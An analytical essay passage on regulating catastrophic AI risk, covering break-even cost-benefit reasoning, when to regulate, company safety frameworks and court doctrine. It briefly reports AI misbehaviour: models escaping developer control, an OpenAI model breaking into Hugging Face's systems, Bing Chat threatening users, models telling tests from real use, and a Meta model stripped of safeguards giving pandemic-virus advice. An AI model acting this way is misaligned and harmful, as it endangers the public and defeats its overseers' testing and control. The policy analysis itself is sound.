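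Carpenter and colleagues divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Each new story moves a disaster from the third group to the second. An analyst who studies only history will miss most of the second group and underestimate the risk. Having different people write the stories and price the risks should also limit exaggeration, since a frightening story still has to convince the underwriters. This only works if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an anxious group could push the estimate above a government's threshold for banning a technology.

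The method does not yet produce usable probabilities. The paper contains a mathematical model but no estimates of any actual AI risk. The terrorism exercise is also a weak precedent because it leaves out likelihood, the harder half of the job.

The process also has no way to correct a bad guess about likelihood. Car insurers learn from their mistakes because drivers keep having accidents, but Carpenter and colleagues concede that imagined disasters offer no such check. Their model assumes that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero, in which case more guesses lead to a better estimate. But if every underwriter overestimates the danger tenfold, more guesses only make them more confident in the wrong answer. The same is true of errors about how often a disaster would happen. Detailed stories also overlap, so adding up their probabilities could count some disasters twice,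 and the total would still leave out disasters that nobody has imagined.

The method looks more promising for the other numbers in the break-even formula. An underwriter can estimate the loss from a specific attack on a specific subway, and a story with a clear turning point helps officials estimate how much a rule would reduce the risk. Suppose the attack would kill 1,000 people, a loss of $10 billion if each death is valued at $10 million, and that a $50 million-a-year system for detecting suspicious requests to AI models would stop half of such attacks. The break-even probability is $50 million / (0.5 × $10 billion), or 1% a year. Officials would then have to judge whether such an attack is likely more than once a century. They could draw on the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, though it killed far fewer people. There is no such precedent for a model that permanently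 escapes its developer's control.

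## Acting now or waiting for evidence

Someone who thinks a risk justifies a rule still has to decide when to make it. By waiting a year, they might learn that the danger was imaginary or that a different rule would work better, but they might also have too little time left to act. Two people who agree on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about timing if they expect to learn different amounts by waiting.

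### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, a 1974 paper by the economists Arrow and Fisher, examines decisions that nobody can undo, such as developing a wilderness. Suppose a government could dam a valley. The dam is worth 55 if the government builds it now and 50 if it waits ten years. The intact valley is worth either nothing or 100, with equal chances, and in ten years everyone will know which.

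Building the dam now gains 55 and destroys a valley worth 50 on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test with a net gain of 5. But waiting is worth 25 on average, because the government will then build only if the valley turns out to be worthless, which gives it a 50% chance of gaining 50. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If nobody will learn anything in those ten years, the government might as well decide today.

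With AI, this reasoning supports both acting now and waiting. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, cannot recall them, and nobody can reverse a mass killing. That favours regulating early. But the OECD points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A rule that drives a laboratory abroad or delays a useful medicine does damage that repeal will not undo, and legislatures seldom repeal laws.

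### When to wait: an example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would cause a harm of 100 if it is. Regulating now costs 5 and removes the danger completely. Ignoring it forever would cause an average harm of 10, so regulating is worth the money.

The government could also wait until it knows whether the danger is real. If it isn't, waiting costs nothing. If it is, there is a probability q that the government finds out too late and suffers the harm. Otherwise it regulates in time and pays 5. The expected cost of waiting is:

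0.1 × (100q + 5(1 − q)) = 0.5 + 9.5q

Waiting is cheaper than regulating now if q is below about 47%.

Suppose the government waits but makes companies report accidents and test results in the meantime. The reporting costs 0.5, and the earlier warnings lower q from 50% to 20%.

| Policy | Cost now | Expected cost later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Regulate now | 5 | 0 | 5 |
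| Wait (q = 50%) | 0 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Wait, with a reporting duty (q = 20%) | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The reporting duty is the cheapest option by a wide margin. If the other numbers stay the same, it remains the cheapest for anyone who puts the chance of the harm between about 2% and 19%. Waiting is cheapest for someone with a lower estimate, and regulating at once is cheapest for someone with a higher one.

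The result depends heavily on q. If the reports give no earlier warning, q stays at 50% and the total rises to 5.75, which is worse than either regulating now or waiting without the duty. A slow government also raises q, because an early warning may be no more useful than a late one if the legislature then argues about the danger for three years.

The case for acting early is stronger if the rule is easy to undo. Suppose the government regulates now, learns that the danger was imaginary, and repeals the rule after incurring only 2 of the 5 in costs. Regulating now then costs 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 on average, which is even less than the reporting duty. Plain waiting is better only if q is below about 19%. The NIH did something like this when it loosened its guidelines on recombinant DNA. A legislature could get a similar effect by giving a statute an expiry date.

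### The evidence dilemma

After a summit on AI safety in 2023, governments commissioned regular scientific reviews of AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One of these reviews, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

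*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the dilemma, in which early measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition adds that they might be harmful and might become entrenched. In that version, acting early can lead to mistakes that are hard to reverse, just as waiting can.

Evidence is slow to arrive partly because companies keep it to themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know which safety problems came up in training and how their models did on internal tests, and that they often have more capable models than those available to the public. Outside scientists can't easily repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A government that waits for evidence will therefore learn less than the companies do, and learn it later.

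The review illustrates the problem. It covered evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that current AI systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. That conclusion may well have been correct, since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was not a permanent escape. But an official who relied on the review that month was using evidence at least seven months old.

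*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends that institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they don't know, watch the results and revise their controls. This is sensible, but someone needs the power both to tighten and to loosen those controls. The official who reviews thresholds under the FRONTIER Act would not have the power to do both.

### How much evidence to demand

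In September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence, because major legislation might do more harm than good if lawmakers don't understand the risks. They did not define "highly committal" or say how much evidence would be enough. The most natural reading is that the harder a law is to reverse, the more lawmakers should know before passing it, which is close to Arrow and Fisher's argument.

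They still wanted governments to act in the meantime. They supported more transparency from developers, possibly including a registry of capable models, and an early warning system that would combine laboratory tests with reports of real accidents. They also wanted researchers to study marginal risk, which is the risk AI adds beyond that of older tools such as search engines.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that the United States should depart from existing regulation only once it understands AI's marginal risks. He recalled that many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and said that much more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security. He added that people had also predicted deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential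 election, but he had seen no meaningful example of it.

Casado cited academic experts to support his position, but Bommasani and colleagues applied their high standard only to highly committal policy. His condition covers any new AI rule, including a cheap reporting duty, so it would rule out the best option in the example above. He was open about his interests, telling an audience that December, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" (Fortune, 2024).

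His examples are a fair warning against alarmism, but we can learn little about a much stronger model from a false alarm about a weak one. His point about security is also out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked hackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported a sudden increase in calls for evidence-based policy around this time. Many came from people who doubted that AI could ever be catastrophic, and implied that governments should leave such risks alone until they knew more. But people also demand more evidence of concrete harms. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser, dismissed rules against AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" because he had seen no "massive evidence" of it. Biased hiring software is supposed to be one of the easy cases for regulation, so a strict enough evidence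 standard can block almost any rule.

Someone also has to decide what good evidence is. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence people submit to American agencies, notes that no single body can form an expert consensus on AI. A commenter may offer evidence to widen an agency's options or to narrow them to the commenter's preferred policy.

### Why the available evidence may mislead

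Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote Helberg's remark, along with others like it, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a reply to advocates of evidence-based policy. They argue that the evidence policymakers have is not a fair sample of the risks.

Developers can fairly easily find and remove openly hateful statements about a group from a model's answers, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or characteristics, which is harder to detect. Standard tests don't always help, because many tests of harmlessness mostly measure how capable a model is.

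Harms that have happened before are also easier to find evidence for. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. An AI system could similarly look safe until it causes harm.

Companies can also choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause, so other researchers could not learn from it.

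A high evidence standard will therefore tend to exclude abstract risks even if they are real. But it also excludes dangers that don't exist, such as polywater, and a government that abandoned the standard would need another way to rule them out. Casper and colleagues partly accept this, agreeing that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay rules that restrict what companies may do.

Their most serious charge is that industry shapes the research. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or received funding from big technology companies. Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers who signed the 2024 statement had industry positions they did not disclose in it. A notice added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The signatories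 should have told readers about these positions, but holding them doesn't make their argument wrong.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the way tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco, later turned against the company's campaign and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

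Concrete harms can also be hard to regulate, even when the evidence is strong. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, and statisticians could count the victims, but opposition from the wealthy tobacco industry still delayed strong rules for decades.

The parallel with AI catastrophe is weaker. Much of the evidence against tobacco already existed when companies disputed it, whereas nobody has conclusive evidence about whether a future model will escape control. AI Frontiers also acknowledges that some leading figures in AI draw attention to its risks, which tobacco executives did not do. The comparison fits best where a company knows about a danger and the public doesn't. Oil companies, for instance, privately expected severe harm from climate change while misleading the public about it. The comparison is a good argument for making AI companies disclose what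 they know, but a weaker one for banning anything.

### Process rules as a source of evidence

Casper and colleagues mostly want disclosure. They distinguish outcome rules, which govern what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is an outcome rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence may justify delaying an outcome rule but is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

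They propose 15 goals, including registering the most advanced models with the government, assessing risks, documenting how to shut a model down, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. None requires the government to decide in advance which disaster it fears most. They also hope that written records will change how companies behave. Lawyers often advise companies not to write about dangers in emails, because the emails may end up in court. If the law required companies to record the dangers they found, and outsiders could read those records, companies would have more reason to deal with the dangers.

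Casper and colleagues say that process rules usually cost far less than outcome rules, but they give no figures. Their main evidence is that large developers have already promised to do much of what such rules would require. Those promises suggest a low cost but also a smaller benefit, because a company that would have assessed its risks anyway changes little when the assessment becomes compulsory. The law would mainly let outsiders see the results and prevent the company from stopping its assessments when they became inconvenient.

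Some process rules cause long delays. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. It doesn't forbid any project, however destructive, but the full studies that agencies finished between 2010 and 2018 took about four and a half years on average. A project can't start until the agency finishes the paperwork, and opponents can sue over anything it left out, so agencies write very long documents.

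Registering a model or reporting an accident need not delay anything, so these duties probably place little burden on developers. Independent risk assessments could be much more burdensome if developers had to wait for the results before releasing a model, since a few months is a long time in this industry.

Process rules can also turn into something closer to outcome rules. Casper and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that if disclosure leads to stricter laws, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is a good reply about future legislation, but one of their 15 goals would let courts compare a defendant's safety documents with its competitors'. A company could then lose a lawsuit for doing less than its rivals, even though no legislature had decided how much was enough.

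Process rules can be worth adopting even if they aren't very cheap. In the earlier example, the reporting duty could cost up to 2.6, over half as much as regulating now, and still be the better option. But it has to provide a warning in time, which is less certain because Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well current risk management practices work. They also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed even if a company ran every test the law required.

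The academics on the two sides have moved closer since 2024. In the summer of 2025, Bommasani told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't paralyse governments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, takes much the same view. Bommasani and Casper also both helped write the 2026 international review, though it deliberately recommends no policies.

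The investors have changed their position less. a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used* says that governments should rely on existing law where they can, and that any new AI law should clearly define the marginal risks and target harms directly. It would be hard to write a law about loss of control that met this condition.

### Commitments with a trigger

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to respond in a specific way if a test gives a certain result. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use if its model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. Someone who expects this to happen within a year can support the promise, and so can someone who expects it never to happen, because they think the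 developer will never have to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a similar blueprint for matching possible developments in AI to policy responses.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these contain such commitments. A typical one works as follows:

1. The company describes how a model could contribute to a disaster, and identifies the abilities it would need.
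2. It sets a threshold for each ability and tests new models against it. Some companies set an earlier alarm as well, because a model may improve between tests.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguards it promised and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Some of the promises are drastic. Meta says in its framework that it will not release a model with "high" risk and will stop developing one with "critical" risk.

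The trigger is often the weak point. Amazon's framework refers to abilities with the potential to cause "significant harm to the public", which leaves much to Amazon's judgment. xAI bases its thresholds on scores in public tests. These are much clearer, but the tests may measure the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues add that there is no established way to check, before a model is released, its developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

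If a test result is unclear, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons, so they added safeguards as a precaution, in effect requiring evidence of safety. A company that required evidence of danger could have done nothing in response to the same results. A commitment that doesn't specify which kind of evidence is required can therefore be read in almost opposite ways.

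Companies can also withdraw a commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that a new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #160* (2026) that the new version went back on previous promises. Anthropic's reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it, but that risk already existed when Anthropic made the pledge.

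A government that waits because it expects companies to keep such promises is taking a risk. In the earlier example, the reporting duty brought the total cost down to 2.9, assuming that someone always acts on a timely warning. If the chance that nobody acts is more than about 28%, regulating now has the lower total cost.

Writing the trigger into law would prevent a company from dropping it on its own. In December 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that a 14-day version already applies inside Anthropic. A speed limit helps people catch problems more directly than a reporting duty does, because it gives them more time before the next model arrives. It also restricts what companies may do, so a government that adopted it would be making an outcome rule before the harm had happened.

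## What courts require of a rule against a possible harm

Companies often challenge expensive rules in court, so a government that acts before a harm has happened needs to know what judges will accept. Abstract risks can cause trouble there because a regulator may have to show that the risk justifies a rule, and a private plaintiff may have to show that it has already injured them. Judges have been far more willing to accept a mere risk as enough from regulators than from private plaintiffs.

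### Benzene and "significant risk"

By 1977 researchers had good evidence that breathing large amounts of benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, responded by cutting the legal limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. It had very little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million or below. It relied on its general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to assume that no level is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

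Industry groups challenged OSHA's new benzene limit and won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The main opinion, by Justice John Paul Stevens, read the workplace safety statute as requiring OSHA to find a "significant risk" before regulating. OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed such a risk. The agency had not tried to show this, and had in effect required industry to prove that benzene was safe.

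Stevens's test is easier to pass than it may sound. He wrote that it was not a "mathematical straitjacket". He suggested that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well act on a one in a thousand chance of dying from gasoline vapour. OSHA did not have to wait for deaths before regulating, and it could rely on any reputable body of scientific opinion and err on the side of protecting workers.

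OSHA might have won even with its opponents' numbers. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would kill at most two workers in about 30,000 every six years. That is about one worker in 2,000 over a 45-year career, half the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. OSHA rejected the estimate and never argued that two deaths were enough. In 1987 it adopted the same limit again, this time with estimates of the deaths it would prevent. Workers had gone without that protection for about nine years because OSHA hadn't made the required finding the first time.

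Only four of the nine justices supported Stevens's reading. As Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* explains, Justice William Rehnquist voted against the limit on the separate ground that Congress had given the labor secretary too little guidance. Officials followed Stevens's test anyway. According to a Justice Department brief, the secretary later applied it to dust in cottonseed oil mills and found too little evidence of significant risk to justify tighter limits, although medical experts unanimously recommended monitoring the workers' health.

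Stevens had encouraged monitoring of this kind. If OSHA set a limit of 5 parts per million, he wrote, it could still require medical tests for workers exposed to less, and the results might justify a lower limit later. Casper and colleagues make essentially the same argument for process rules on AI.

### Leaded gasoline

A different statute can let a regulator act on much weaker evidence. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. About 90% of the lead in the air came from cars, but people also absorbed lead from food, and some children ate old paint. Once lead is in the blood, its source makes no difference, so nobody could isolate the harm from gasoline. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of gasoline to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years.

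Makers of lead additives argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm. At the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, two of the first three judges to hear the case largely agreed. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the two judges wanted factual support for a finding that car emissions added a measurable amount of lead to the body and that this amount caused a significant health hazard.

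In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full D.C. Circuit reversed a panel's decision by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so "endanger" does not require actual harm. He also rejected the argument that the harm must at least be probable. Danger depends on both probability and severity, he wrote, so a small chance of great harm can justify a rule, as can a large chance of lesser harm.

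Wright relied on a recent case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns with drinking water. Another appeals court had treated the fibres as a danger based on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" that swallowing them caused cancer. That court gave the company a reasonable time to stop because the risk was somewhat remote.

This reasoning seems to suit AI catastrophes, since it lets severity make up for a low probability. In the EPA's case, though, nobody disputed that lead was poisonous at high doses or that people could absorb it from the air. An agency worried about models escaping control would be less sure how the harm would happen and how much of it there would be.

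Congress evidently approved of the result. In 1977 it rewrote several parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health, the same phrase it used for the ozone layer. The average American's blood lead level fell by over a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

### Predictions and deference

Courts also give agencies a lot of room to make scientific predictions. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing officials to assume that nuclear waste, once permanently buried, would release no radiation. Nobody had built a permanent repository, and an appeals court thought the commission had not taken the uncertainty seriously enough. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The commission had discussed what it did not know and had made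 pessimistic assumptions elsewhere in its analysis. The Court held that judges should generally be at their "most deferential" when reviewing an agency's predictions "at the frontiers of science".

The commission was predicting that burial would be safe. Courts would give the same deference to an agency that looked at the evidence on AI catastrophes and reasonably decided to do nothing.

In 2024 the Supreme Court reduced another kind of deference when *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* overruled the Chevron doctrine. Since 1984, that doctrine had required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. In the case, a federal agency had made herring fishermen pay up to about $710 a day for observers on their boats, and the statute was unclear about whether the agency could do this.

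Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy after *Loper Bright*, so the decision matters less for scientific uncertainty than people sometimes assume. Congress can also give an agency discretion expressly, for instance by telling it to set "reasonable" limits. But an agency can no longer expect judges to accept its reading of a vague safety law. In *Ethyl*, the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger". They could not do that today, though Wright also thought the plain meaning of the words supported the EPA.

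This makes a statute's definitions more important for AI. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act without defining "loss of control", a judge would ultimately decide what the term meant. An agency that stretched an old statute to cover frontier models would be in an even weaker position, because in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

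Courts require much less of legislatures than of agencies. When a law regulates business without restricting speech or discriminating against a protected group, an American court asks only whether the legislature could have had a rational reason for it. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that "rational speculation" without evidence is enough. Before passing SB 53, California's legislators therefore did not need to make the kind of finding that OSHA failed to make.

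### Hypothetical risks in Europe and in trade law

In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make livestock grow faster. Governments worried that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had advised that the drug posed no immediate risk. Pfizer, the world's only manufacturer of the drug, sued.

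In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU court held that a precautionary measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. The authorities do not have to prove that the risk is real or how large it is, but the available science must adequately support their concern. They may also reject their scientific committee's advice if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The EU had laboratory evidence that resistance could spread, including an experiment on rats, and the court upheld the ban.

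World Trade Organization (WTO) judges took a similar view of risk but reached the opposite result. The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban as an unfair barrier to trade. WTO rules require governments to base such measures on a risk assessment. In 1998, the Appellate Body held that the assessment must address more than the "theoretical uncertainty" that always remains because scientists can never prove that a substance will never hurt anyone. It did not require any minimum level of risk, and it allowed governments to rely on a minority view among respected scientists. The EU lost because most of its studies examined the hormones in general rather than residues in meat from treated cattle.

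A government can sometimes keep a rule after losing a case if it accepts the penalty. The EU kept its ban, and the United States responded with tariffs on about $117 million a year of European goods.

An argument that no one can prove an AI model safe would probably fail in both of these courts, because no one can prove anything else safe either. Evidence that a particular model had helped testers plan a biological attack would support a rule much better, even if nobody had carried out such an attack.

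### Suing over something that might happen

A private plaintiff in an American federal court needs "standing", which means an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) is the leading case on injuries that have not happened. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They expected the surveillance to include their own calls to clients and sources, and some had started flying overseas to talk in person.

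The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four. It held that a future injury must be "certainly impending", although it noted that some earlier cases had accepted a "substantial risk". For the plaintiffs to be injured, the government would have to target their contacts, use this law instead of some other power, get a judge's approval, succeed in intercepting communications and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations. The majority thought this chain too speculative. It also refused to count the travel costs as an injury, because otherwise anyone could create one by spending money to avoid a harm they feared.

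In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court let only those 1,853 claim damages for the inaccurate files, because nobody outside the company had seen the other files. A risk of imminent and substantial harm can justify an order to stop doing something, but a risk of future harm does not by itself entitle anyone to damages.

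Massachusetts did better with climate change. It challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court agreed, again by five to four, that it had standing. Rising seas had already begun to cover land that the state owned. American cars caused only a small part of the warming, and regulating them would only slow it, but the majority thought this was enough for standing. It also gave some extra weight to a state's being the one to sue. The Court held that the EPA could not refuse to act because of uncertainty unless it showed that the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgment.

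Someone who sued in federal court to prevent an AI catastrophe would look more like the lawyers in *Clapper* than like Massachusetts. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that attorneys are sceptical of such suits. Four nonprofit groups sued anyway in November 2026. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, and that the groups are suing under California's unfair competition law and claim they were injured by having to divert resources from their other work. They want a judge to stop the companies from building anything more powerful than their best current systems, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's summary of a Politico report.

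That injury resembles the travel costs in *Clapper*, but the groups sued in state court, where federal standing rules do not apply. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's highest court decided that an organization can sue under the same law if it diverted staff time to counter a threat to its existing mission and did not spend that time on the lawsuit. The groups may therefore get a hearing, but they would still have to persuade a judge to halt the research of five companies.

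The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed a narrower suit against OpenAI in September. It asked for an order against using OpenAI's technology to break into other people's computer systems, as OpenAI's models had done to Hugging Face. A judge could issue that order without deciding how AI will affect humanity's future.

Rules on standing also make it easier to challenge a safety rule for being too strict than for being too weak. A company that must obey the rule can easily show an injury, because compliance costs money. The people the rule protects usually can't show one if the rule is too weak. Lawsuits will therefore tend to weaken rules on abstract risks, unless a state or the legislature steps in.

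### Why liability works poorly for the largest harms

Dickinson and others would rather let people sue after a harm has happened. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a catastrophe whose losses would exceed its assets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose an accident would cost $1 trillion, and the company responsible could pay $50 billion before going bankrupt. A precaution costs $200 million a year and lowers the annual chance of the accident from 1% to 0.9%. This saves society an average of 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, which is five times what the precaution costs. But it saves the company only 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. A company that cared only about money would skip the precaution, even if courts worked perfectly and every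 victim sued.

*The Developing Law of AI Regulation* lists difficulties with relying on courts to impose liability, including the scale of AI harms and the trouble plaintiffs would have proving causation. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a Meta model for about $200, and the model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. If a terrorist used that model to start an outbreak, a court would have to decide how much of the blame belonged to Meta.

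Legislatures can fix some of this. Since January 2026, defendants in California have not been able to escape liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Governments could also require insurance, though insurers limit how much they will cover, as they did for nuclear plants before the Price-Anderson Act. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes another remedy. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a huge one, a court would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. The company would then pay for a possible catastrophe in instalments, while it still had the money. This depends on small accidents happening first, and on judges and juries estimating the same probabilities that regulators struggle to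 estimate.

### Concrete harms in court

Laws against concrete harms have had at least as much trouble in American courts, mostly on free speech grounds. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, with an AI imitation of her voice. California soon banned certain deceptive election videos for the months before a vote. The ban covered videos "reasonably likely" to damage a candidate's reputation or chances and required large labels on parodies.

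Kohls sued. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law that October and struck it down in August 2025. A law that restricts speech because of its content generally has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest in the least restrictive way available. Mendez accepted that California had a serious interest in fair elections, but thought the state could rely on narrower tools, such as defamation suits and speech pointing out that a video was fake.

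Under strict scrutiny, a legislature needs more than rational speculation to justify a law. California banned the sale of violent video games to children, citing studies that linked such games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), partly because the studies showed a correlation but did not prove that the games caused aggression. So courts can demand the strongest evidence even for a fairly modest harm if the remedy restricts speech.

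Bans on sharing intimate images are more likely to survive a court challenge. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court upheld, under strict scrutiny, a law against sharing real private sexual images without consent. The state's 2026 ban on "nudification" technology is legally riskier because it targets companies whose tools make the images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), the ban covers technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to a picture that did not show one, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) argues that the ban is not narrowly tailored but accepts that people have good reason to dislike these apps.

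CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that only one legislator voted against the ban. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in July 2026, days before the ban took effect. A federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge did not reach the free-speech question, and xAI has appealed.

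The first state AI law the federal government challenged also addressed a concrete harm. The Justice Department has a task force that exists only to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, its first constitutional challenge in an AI case, according to Fox News' *Trump DOJ jumps into Musk xAI court battle*. Colorado's law required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring.

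National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out the arguments against the law. xAI claimed that the law would force it to change what its chatbot, Grok, says, and that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states. The Justice Department objected that the law exempted efforts to increase diversity, and so allowed some kinds of discrimination while forbidding others. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being. Its legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one, which gave the challengers much of what they wanted without a court ruling.

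### Frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, but no court appears to have ruled on whether any of them is constitutional. The most serious objection might be that they compel speech, because they make companies publish safety plans and reports.

A case about a different California law gives some idea of how courts might rule. That law requires xAI to publish basic information about its training data, which xAI argues is unconstitutional "compelled speech". IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'* reports that a judge refused to block the law. Supporters rely on a doctrine that lets governments require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about a product. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* describes the state's defence of the law on appeal.

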